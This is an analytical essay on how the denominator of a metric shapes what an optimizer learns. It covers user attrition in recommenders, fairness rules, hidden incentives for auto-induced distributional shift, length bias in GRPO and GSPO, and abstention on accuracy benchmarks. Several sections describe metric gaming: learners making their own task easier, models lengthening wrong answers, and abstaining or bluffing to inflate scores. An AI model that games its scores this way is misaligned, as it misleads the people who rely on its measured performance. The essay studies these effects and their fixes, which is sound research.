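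How much this matters depends on whether bad service makes people leave and on what happens when engineers retrain the system on those who remain.

### A fault that raised revenue per user

Per-user metrics can improve while a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a fault in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful.

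Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches, so a team judged on queries could have met its goal by making the search engine worse. To find a safer measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users have 10 sessions each, with 2 queries per session, or 20,000 queries in total. If poor results raise queries per session to 2.4 and lower sessions per user to 9.5, the total rises to 22,800. If a fifth of the users then move to a rival, the total falls to 18,240.

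Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves, because people find answers faster, but a fall can also mean that people have given up. The number of users can't be the measure in an experiment, because the experimenters fix it when they divide people between the two versions. Kohavi and colleagues therefore chose sessions per user, because they reasoned that satisfied people come back more often. They assumed that a better experience would eventually bring in more users too.

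Sessions per user is a good measure in an experiment because someone who tries the new version once and never returns still counts in the denominator, as in a fixed cohort. It would be a worse target for a company that divides each month's sessions by that month's active users, because the ratio rises when people who rarely search leave.

Short experiments can also miss the damage. glinden (2012), a blogger who had worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests there and stayed up for months before the company could show that they were reducing revenue. Much better evidence comes from the music service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Their response to the advertising was three times as large as a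 one-month test would have found.

Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, attributes 41 per cent of the fall in listening to fewer active listeners, 41 per cent to fewer days per listener and 18 per cent to fewer hours. It calls each figure a decline, but they add up to 100 and appear to be shares of the total fall. If so, a measure of hours per active listener would have missed about two-fifths of the fall.

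These experiments are strong evidence that worse service drives people away, but they don't show that a system built for the average user has that effect, because the advertising did not favour a majority at a minority's expense.

### How a balanced population loses one group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, explain how it could. Learning algorithms usually minimise average loss, where loss is a numerical measure of error. A small group contributes little to the average, so the algorithm tends to make more errors on it. Some of its members leave, and the next version learns from data that contain even fewer of them. The number of users in group k changes from one round to the next by the rule

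λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where λₖ is the expected number of users, Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share who stay at that loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose the share of a group's users who leave each round equals its error rate R, so that ν(R) = 1 − R. A group that b people join each round then settles at b/R users, where departures equal arrivals. The speech recogniser's first group stays at 900 users if 45 people join each round, and its second group stays at 100 if 40 join. The first group makes up nine-tenths of all users but only about half of newcomers. The average error rate is about 21 per cent among newcomers and 8.5 per cent among all users. The table shows where the numbers settle if the error rates change and arrivals do not.

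| | First group | Second group | All users | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 900 (5% errors) | 100 (40%) | 1,000 | 8.5% |
| More weight on the first group | 1,000 (4.5%) | 80 (50%) | 1,080 | 7.9% |
| Equal error rates | 450 (10%) | 400 (10%) | 850 | 10% |

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) points out that overall accuracy can improve as a badly served group shrinks, as happens in the second row. The company also gains users in that row, so neither its average error nor its total number of users would reveal the problem. Equal error rates quadruple the second group but leave the company with 150 fewer users overall.

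The groups don't have to start out unequal. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues gave each of two groups 1,000 users and 1,000 newcomers per round. One straight boundary could classify both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. The classifier began with similar, high accuracy for both. Chance then left slightly fewer people in one group, the next classifier favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the first. (That group can't vanish completely while 1,000 people join it every round, but its share can become tiny as the other group grows.)

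A simpler example shows when a small difference grows. Half of a service's users have the value 1 and half have −1. The service gives everyone the same number, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and their value. The mean minimizes the average loss, so when the groups are equal the service chooses 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. Suppose the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), which is about 37 per cent here, and enough newcomers arrive to keep each group at 1,000.

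If chance makes the groups 1,010 and 990, the mean moves to 0.01. The loss falls to about 0.98 in the larger group and rises to about 1.02 in the smaller one. More of the larger group therefore stay, and the next round begins with about 1,011 and 989. The gap has grown from 20 to 22 and keeps growing by about 10 per cent a round while it is small.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition. When K groups have equal numbers and equal loss R, the balance is unstable if

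ρ > K(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

Here ρ measures how strongly a shift in the mix of users changes the groups' losses, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function, which is negative because higher losses drive people away. In the example, the two groups' losses change at rates of 2 and −2 as the announced number moves, and the average loss has a curvature of 2, so ρ = (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

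Faster turnover can make the balance between the groups stable. If the share who stay were e^(−2 × loss), 86 per cent of users would leave each round, and the evenly divided newcomers who replaced them would shrink the gap in group size by about a third. But if the loss is distance rather than squared distance, the number that minimizes average loss is the median. The median jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group outnumbers the other, so no retention function can keep them balanced.

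Both examples depend on a single model that can't serve everybody well. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related model that a recommender keeps both popular-taste and niche-taste users if their characteristics differ enough for it to tell them apart. When they are harder to distinguish, the niche users can disappear once the share of popular-taste users passes a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was 35 per cent, so the system lost the niche users even though they made up half the population.

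The retention rule also assumes that newcomers arrive at a fixed rate. If people join services where they find others like themselves, a group can shrink because fewer of its members join, as well as because existing members leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 495 users who have a 40 per cent chance of receiving a recommendation and 505 who have a 50 per cent chance. Users who receive none leave, and newcomers tend to resemble the people already there. The better-served group comes to dominate. In a similar simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), one group fell from about half of the users to 8.9 per cent.

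### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising worst-case loss instead of average loss. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data. The designer limits the reweighting by choosing the smallest group to protect, but doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In practice, the algorithm ignores losses below a threshold η and minimises the average squared excess, (loss − η)², for the rest.

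For example, suppose nine users each have a loss of 0.2 and a tenth user has a loss of 1. A change that cuts the nine users' losses to 0.15 and raises the tenth's to 1.2 lowers the average loss from 0.28 to 0.255. Worst-case training with a threshold of 0.5 rejects this change because the tenth user's squared excess over the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.49, while the other nine contribute nothing before or after.

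In the two-group simulation, this method kept accuracy at about 80 per cent. Hashimoto and colleagues then tried it on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five models to minimize average loss and five to minimize worst-case loss, with African-American English making up between 10 and 90 per cent of the tweets. One thousand people recruited online each used one model to help them copy ten tweets from one of the dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

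Among people copying tweets in African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who said they would continue from 0.7 to 0.85. The figures for Standard American English fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the method can improve service for a minority while making it only slightly worse for the majority. It is weaker evidence about whether users leave, because Hashimoto and colleagues assigned the dialects, asked people what they would do, and then simulated how user numbers would change over later rounds.

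Worst-case training concentrates on the highest losses, so it can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from mislabelled data or from someone deliberately submitting nonsense. The people with the highest losses may also not be the demographic group the designer hoped to protect, so Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

### Fairness rules that make people leave

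Another approach is to require equal treatment of known groups, but the wrong kind of equality can drive people away. Suppose a diagnostic tool ranks patients perfectly, and half of one group and 30 per cent of another are ill. Without constraints, the tool would make no errors. If a rule requires it to flag the same share of both groups and the first group is larger, it makes the fewest errors overall by flagging half of each. This causes no errors in the first group but gives false alarms to 20 per cent of the second, so if errors make people leave, the rule drives out the second group.

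Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, analysed this problem under three common rules, which give both groups the same cut-off score, the same selection rate or the same false positive rate. When errors drive departures, any of these rules can worsen the imbalance. They prove that, under certain conditions, once a group's share begins to fall it keeps falling, because the system gives the group less weight after each departure. In their simulations, one group could end up with most of the places even when more newcomers came from the other.

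Requiring equal loss avoids this, because both groups then lose the same share of their members each round. Their sizes settle in the same ratio as their arrivals, as in the last row of the speech recogniser's table (450 to 400, from arrivals of 45 and 40). But equal loss works only if errors are what drives people away. Loan applicants may leave because they were rejected, even if the decision was correct, and equal selection could then be the better rule. A designer has to know why people leave before choosing what to equalise. Zhang and colleagues assumed the reason in all their simulations, including those using real census data on income.

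### Drift and incentive

In all these models, departures are a side effect. The algorithm fits whoever is present in each round, and its score for that round does not improve if anyone leaves. An optimizer whose score also depends on later rounds could raise that score by driving away people whose behaviour is hard to predict.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would raise its score. The incentive is revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it given unlimited training, and hidden if it would not. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks would score better if its users were more predictable, but if training scores each prediction separately, the recommender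 doesn't learn to drive less predictable users away.

A second round of selection can reveal a learner's incentive to make its own task easier. In population-based training, many learners run in parallel, and an outer loop regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that made its task easier a few steps ago now scores higher, so the outer loop copies it.

Krueger and colleagues checked this with two simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers whose mean is zero, so it should always predict zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict at the next step. In the second, cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should never cooperate.

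Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. With the outer loop, large populations of learners often gave up accuracy or reward at the current step to make the next one easier, even though nobody had changed the reward. More frequent selection made this worse. Q-learning, a simple learning method, also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues had chosen to make this possible.

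The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, which puts it at a disadvantage when the outer loop compares the learners. In both tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was in small populations with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

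Krueger and colleagues simulated news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal if the top article interested them, and seeing an article increased their interest in its topic. The population usually ended up with a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation had drift built in, so the important result is that adding an outer training loop made it faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop also changed the user base more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

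Context swapping did not noticeably slow this drift. The copies of the environment began with identical users but diverged, and Krueger and colleagues think the best recommendations for one copy were then wrong for another. Real groups of users would also diverge, so swapping recommenders between them would probably fail for the same reason.

A company that compares many versions of a recommender and keeps those with the best figures after three months is also running an outer loop. If the figures cover only people who are still active, the company will tend to favour versions that have lost their worst-served users, even if no engineer intends this. Counting everyone assigned to a version, including those who have left, would remove this incentive, but changing how each version learns would not.

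### Departures on real platforms

Shashidhar and colleagues provide some of the most direct field evidence. They examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service and counted people as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mainly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mainly played popular music. People who left also tended to click lower in the list of recommendations, which suggests that the top items suited them less well. But niche listeners may differ in other ways, such as using several services or being quicker to cancel any of them.

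An experiment can deal with that problem. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, ran one on a Japanese job site for four weeks in late 2025. About 3,000 recruiters saw candidates in order of their predicted chance of a match, which maximises the expected number of matches. About 3,000 others saw a list that ranked suitable candidates higher if recruiters had recently contacted them fewer than three times. Candidates' odds of leaving were 4.3 per cent lower with the second list, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time if the lists had the same effect.

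The test couldn't settle the question because it was short and slightly more than half of the candidates had appeared to recruiters in both groups, which would have hidden part of any real effect. Ute and colleagues found no sign that helping neglected candidates made companies more likely to leave. The first list maximised a total, so switching from an average to a total doesn't by itself protect badly served users.

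People sometimes keep using a system that treats them badly. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of an online platform for drivers, found that minority drivers were more likely than others to keep using it, and that new minority drivers were no more likely to leave than other new drivers. People with few alternatives may put up with poor treatment, in which case counting departures would underestimate the harm.

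There are also theoretical reasons to think that retraining doesn't always make things worse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that, in several settings, repeated retraining identifies the causes of people's behaviour that don't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is stronger. This is more reassuring about how users behave than about which users remain, because people who have left no longer supply data.

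### An experiment on a live product

To settle the question, a company would have to observe the full cycle of departures and retraining. It could randomly assign users to two versions of a service and retrain each version only on data from its own users. The first would minimise average loss over the users who remained. The second would use the same model but keep each group's starting weight even as members left. If the worst-served group shrank faster under the first version, feedback between departures and training would be causing the difference. A third version could test worst-case training. On a job site, where recruiters and candidates affect each other, the company would need to assign whole cities to each version instead of individual users.

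Before the experiment, the researchers would measure each person's error rate on a standard set of tasks to identify the badly served users before any of them left. They would then follow everyone, recording zero sessions for people who did not use the system.

The experiment would have to be large and last well over a year. In another test at Pandora, with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect of advertising on listening took more than a year to settle. Researchers would need about 8,000 badly served users per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in yearly departures from 30 to 28 per cent. That means about 80,000 users per version if a tenth of all users are badly served. If the measure were sessions per user, running the experiment longer would not make up for having fewer users. Kohavi and colleagues found that the estimate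 of this measure barely becomes more precise as the weeks pass.

A further comparison could separate the effect of the incentive from users drifting away on their own. The company would choose updates for half of the users in each version by sessions per active user, and for the other half by sessions per person originally assigned. If badly served people left faster under the first rule, that rule would be driving them out.

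Companies have run experiments that make a service worse. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2016) describes one in which a large search engine deliberately gave some people poorer results to see how it affected their return visits. Testing whether systems that serve the average user drive users away would not require making a service worse on purpose, since many services already train their systems for the average user.

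The researchers should also ask the people who leave where they went. In *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025), simulated users with niche tastes did better when they could switch to a recommender designed for them, and none switched back. If most real users who leave find something similar, the company loses customers, but those customers may be better off.

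## What happens when language models are scored per token or per question attempted

A language model can change two denominators by itself, because it controls how many tokens it writes and, when it may decline to answer, how many questions it attempts. Several popular training methods divide by the number of tokens. The number of attempted questions matters when people report a model's accuracy.

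### Dividing by the length of an answer

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method used to train the model DeepSeek-R1, compares several of a model's answers to the same question. Each answer usually earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of four are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

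Training adjusts the probability of each token, and GRPO spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens by dividing it by the answer's length. The table compares the resulting weight per token with the weight from dividing every answer's advantage by 1,000.

| Answer | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.001 |
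| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Because GRPO divides by the number of tokens in an answer, a wrong answer loses 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore suppresses short mistakes more strongly than long ones, and the mistakes that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described both effects in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that they help explain why models write longer answers as training goes on.

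Nobody set out to improve this ratio. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace GRPO and its relatives back to a single goal, the expected reward of an answer, and length doesn't appear in it. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. The gradient, which is the direction in which training should adjust the model, is therefore the expected value of

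(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(token),

where R is the answer's reward, b is the average reward, π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token, and ∇ stands for how that quantity changes as the model's parameters change. Dividing each answer's term by its own length gives long answers less weight and so changes the direction.

GRPO doesn't maximise reward per token either. That would require dividing each reward by the answer's length before subtracting the average. A wrong answer's reward of 0 would stay 0 at any length, so the model would gain nothing by making its mistakes longer. GRPO subtracts the average first, which makes a wrong answer's score negative, and then divides by length, so the score gets closer to zero as the answer gets longer.

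Reward per token does become the goal in some versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is preferred. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports significantly worse results on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard, when its variant of DPO divides by length. It explains that the model then maximises the average reward of its tokens at the expense of the total. The worse results may not come only from this averaging, because dividing by length also weakened the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

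The division by length may have entered reinforcement learning by accident. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although the formula for PPO, an older method, does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of a fixed size, so dividing by that size is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the length depends on what the model generates, so the same code divides by something the optimizer can change.

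### A constant in place of the length

To fix this, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose dividing every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The choice of constant affects only the size of the updates, as the last column of the table suggests. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

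They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on questions from the MATH dataset. Under both methods, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. After the improvement in reward slowed, answers kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not fall. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, answers also grew longer under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO limited the growth.

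Some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek's answers during training may have come from the division, though it had looked like evidence that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. The division probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because answers also grew at first under Dr. GRPO, when the reward was still rising.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, put more of the blame on the equal credit that GRPO gives to every token. A solution may depend on one crucial step, but the padding around it gets the same credit. They argue that equal credit, followed by the scaling for length, encourages long answers, and that length penalties treat only the symptom. Dr. GRPO still gives every token equal credit but produces shorter wrong answers, which suggests that the scaling causes much of the extra length. Giving more credit to the crucial steps could still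 help, because a constant divisor doesn't distinguish them from padding.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem by changing how much each question counts. The standard deviation is about 0.24 when one answer out of 16 is right, compared with 0.5 when half are right, so dividing by it roughly doubles the weight of the harder question relative to the other. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way. This may not matter much, since *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the constant divisor with and without the standard deviation, and average accuracy over four combinations of model and task was 66.2 per cent both times.

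### Why GSPO shortens answers

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a later method, also divides by length, but it can make answers shorter and shorter because of which answers it ignores. Training usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. To keep the updates stable, these methods use clipping: they compare the probability of what the model wrote under the new and old versions, and discard an update if the probability has already moved too far. GSPO clips whole answers, whereas GRPO clips individual tokens.

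*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this leads to short answers. Clipping whole answers removes many more tokens from training than clipping individual tokens. The usual settings also leave more room for an answer to become likelier than to become less likely (0.25 per cent against 0.2 per cent in their experiments), so GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones. This weakens the pressure to make wrong answers longer, while the pressure to keep right answers short remains. When the researchers trained the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, its answers shrank steadily under GSPO but not under GRPO.

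Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. They compared the two methods on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 11.8% | 11.2% | 2,611 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 14.7% | 13.9% | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 76.7% | 59.2% | 6,757 |
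| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 83.6% | 76.3% | 11,014 |

On the 2024 problems, the gains were 2.9 and 6.9 percentage points, or about one and two extra problems out of 30. The larger model's gain on the 2025 problems was much larger, at 17.1 points. On six benchmarks with images, the average was 44.0 per cent for GRPO, 43.6 for GSPO and 45.6 for LUSPO.

LUSPO's answers were 50 to 60 per cent longer, and the researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of training steps, not at equal answer lengths. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra tokens, which cost money every time someone uses the model. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the image model's training data, answers grew longer under both methods and LUSPO still scored 2.3 points higher on average, so its gain doesn't depend on GSPO's answers collapsing.

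GSPO also divides by length a second time, and LUSPO keeps this division. To measure how far an answer's probability has moved, GSPO takes the nth root of the change, where n is the number of tokens. If every token becomes 1 per cent likelier, an answer of 100 tokens becomes 2.7 times as likely and one of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times as likely, but GSPO's measure is 1.01 for both. *VESPO* (2026) objects that a short answer that has moved moderately and a long one that has moved severely can receive the same weight. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) makes the same criticism and replaces clipping with a smooth weight based on the probability without the root. Late in training, its method scored higher than every clipped method tested in all six settings. The new weight also treats right and wrong answers differently, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the root alone.

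### How much the bias in GRPO matters

Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias in GRPO itself "not very significant", because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, for example, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the two groups' advantages add up to about 6.9 and −6.9. This balance makes answers less likely to become much longer or shorter overall, but right answers can still get shorter while wrong ones get longer, the effect that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported.

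Training on only one kind of answer removes the balance, so the bias should then have its greatest effect. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. Removing the length bias changed accuracy on AIME 2024 from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent when they trained only on wrong answers, and from 34.0 to 33.7 per cent when they trained only on right answers. On AMC 2023, another competition, both changes were below one point. The bias did little harm to accuracy here, and removing it, if anything, lowered accuracy slightly.

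The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. If all the answers to a question have the same length, dividing by that length treats them all alike. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) measured how much answers to the same question varied in length early in training. The standard deviation was 45 per cent of the mean for the model that Mu and colleagues used, and 110 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not already learned to write long solutions from a stronger model. GRPO's division by length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, but training was stable on the other model.

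Removing the division by length also has a drawback, because longer answers give noisier estimates of how to adjust the model. Each token adds some randomness to the gradient, and He and colleagues found that the variance grows roughly in proportion to length. They checked this with 128 answers to one mathematics question. Dividing by length reduces the influence of the noisiest answers. For one answer of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, their formulas give about 74 per cent more noise, relative to the size of the update, with a constant divisor than with GRPO's division by length.

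The extra noise seems to matter more on some tasks than others. In a number puzzle called CountDown, where answers often ran past the length limit, the smaller of the two models He and colleagues tested reached 81.1 per cent with GRPO's division and 78.1 per cent with a constant. On mathematics, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point for both models.

He and colleagues' own method, VL Norm, gives each answer a weight of 1/L divided by the sum of 1/L over the group, where L is the answer's length. It had the highest average accuracy, 69.1 per cent against 68.0 for GRPO. They call it unbiased, but this is true only in a limited sense. Within a group, a 100-token answer still gets ten times the weight per token of a 1,000-token answer, as in GRPO. Unlike in GRPO, updates don't shrink as all the answers get longer. Their proof assumes that updates from answers of every length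 point in the right direction on average, which is false if long answers are more often wrong.

Another common approach, used in the DAPO method, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has equal weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that this makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. With eight right answers of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,000, the wrong answers have twice the total weight. This is correct by the formula for the gradient, because a longer answer contains more choices to adjust, but it can still make training less stable. Huang and colleagues instead average over the tokens in right answers and those in wrong answers separately, then weight each average by its number of answers. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

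| Model and training data | Equal weight per answer (GRPO) | Equal weight per token (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Equal weight per answer beats equal weight per token in three of the four rows. However, equal weight per token wins in three of the four when runs are compared by the best accuracy they reached at any point, so a developer's choice may depend on when training stops. The balanced method is slightly behind equal weight per answer in the first row and ahead of both other methods in the remaining three, but its lead is large only in the third row.

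Practitioners disagree about which division causes length bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes it to weighting every token equally and recommends averaging within each answer, the step that Liu, Chen and colleagues removed. The gradient formula supports Liu, Chen and colleagues about the bias, but averaging within each answer reduces noise, so the guide's advice could still work well for some models.

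### The best length for an answer

Part of this dispute is about whether longer answers are good in themselves. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat fast growth in length as a sign of greater capability. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with various length penalties and plotted accuracy against average answer length. In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with answers of more than 12,000.

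As answers got longer, the model's most common answer to each problem was right more often, but accuracy declined because individual answers differed from it more often. Suppose a model answers each of two problems 100 times. With medium-length answers, it might be right 90 times on the first problem and 30 times on the second, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. With long answers, it might be right 60 times on the first and 50 on the second. Its accuracy falls from 60 to 55 per cent, but the most common answer is now right for both problems. Someone who takes a vote among many answers may therefore want longer ones than someone who relies on a single answer.

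The best length also depends on the problems. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy for two of the models kept rising with length over the whole range, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent for one and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent for the other. This is compatible with LUSPO's results, because GSPO may have kept answers shorter than their best length. It also means that removing a length bias can't be expected to find the best length. If tokens are expensive, the developer still has to choose a fixed penalty per token.

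### Accuracy over attempted questions

A model that is allowed to say "I don't know" can change the denominator of its accuracy by abstaining. Suppose it answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it answers only the 10 it is surest of and gets 9 right, its accuracy over attempted questions rises to 90 per cent. By the marginal rule, attempting another question then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90 per cent, so the model should decline a question on which it is 80 per cent sure. An optimizer scored in this way would abstain as much as it could.

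Counting over all 100 questions keeps the denominator constant but leaves a choice of numerator. If the score is the share of questions answered correctly, a guess can't lower it, so the model should answer everything. If the score is the share answered wrongly, where lower is better, a model that answers nothing gets a perfect score. The next table adds a model that answers the 50 questions it is most sure of and gets 40 right.

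| Score | Answers all 100 (60 right) | Answers 50 (40 right) | Answers 10 (9 right) | Answers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of attempts | 60% | 80% | **90%** | undefined |
| Right, as a share of all questions | **60%** | 40% | 9% | 0% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 10% | 1% | **0%** |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | **30** | 8 | 0 |
| Right answers minus 3 times wrong answers | −60 | **10** | 6 | 0 |

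The choice of denominator can change which model ranks higher. In a September 2025 post about hallucination, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model has a slightly higher share of right answers over all questions, but the newer one has a higher share over the questions each attempted, by 46 per cent to 24.

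### Fixed coverage and averages over coverage

An evaluator can keep the denominator the same for every model by fixing coverage, the share of questions a model answers. For example, each model could rank the questions by confidence, and the evaluator could score only the top half. This suits a hospital that can have doctors check half of its scans and wants software to handle the other half. But any single level of coverage is arbitrary when nobody knows how much users will want.

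A common response is to calculate the error rate at every level of coverage and take the average. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) identifies a flaw in the usual method, which divides the errors at each level by the number of answers given so far, a denominator that is tiny when coverage is low. Suppose a model answers five questions in order of confidence and gets the third and fifth wrong. The error rates after each answer are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, with an average of about 0.20. If the first and fifth are wrong instead, the average is about 0.50, two and a half times as high for the same number of mistakes.

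Traub and colleagues divide the errors at every level of coverage by the total number of questions. The averages in the example become 0.16 and 0.24, so the confident mistake still counts for more, but by a smaller margin. Declining to answer no longer helps, because the evaluator includes every level of coverage and the model can't choose among them. They compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, and the new score substantially changed the rankings on five of them. However, the method requires a confidence for every question and doesn't measure whether a model would decline when it should in actual use.

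### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff partly because most benchmarks give the same zero for a wrong answer as for "I don't know". They propose to state a penalty in the question itself. The instructions name a threshold t and say that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a chance q of being right then expects

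q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if q is above t. This is a fixed charge of t for each attempt, apart from a constant scale. The charge doesn't depend on how well the model has done on other questions, and the model can't pad the score because the evaluator decides how many questions there are.

With the threshold t at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t at 0.75 it is 3 points, as in the last two rows of the table. Both penalties give a higher score for answering 50 questions than for answering 10 or 100. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does, which is little in a pub quiz and a lot in a prescription. Stating the threshold lets an evaluator test the same model at several values and see whether it abstains more often as the penalty rises. A model that misjudges how likely it is to be right will still answer questions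 it should have skipped, and it should lose points for that.

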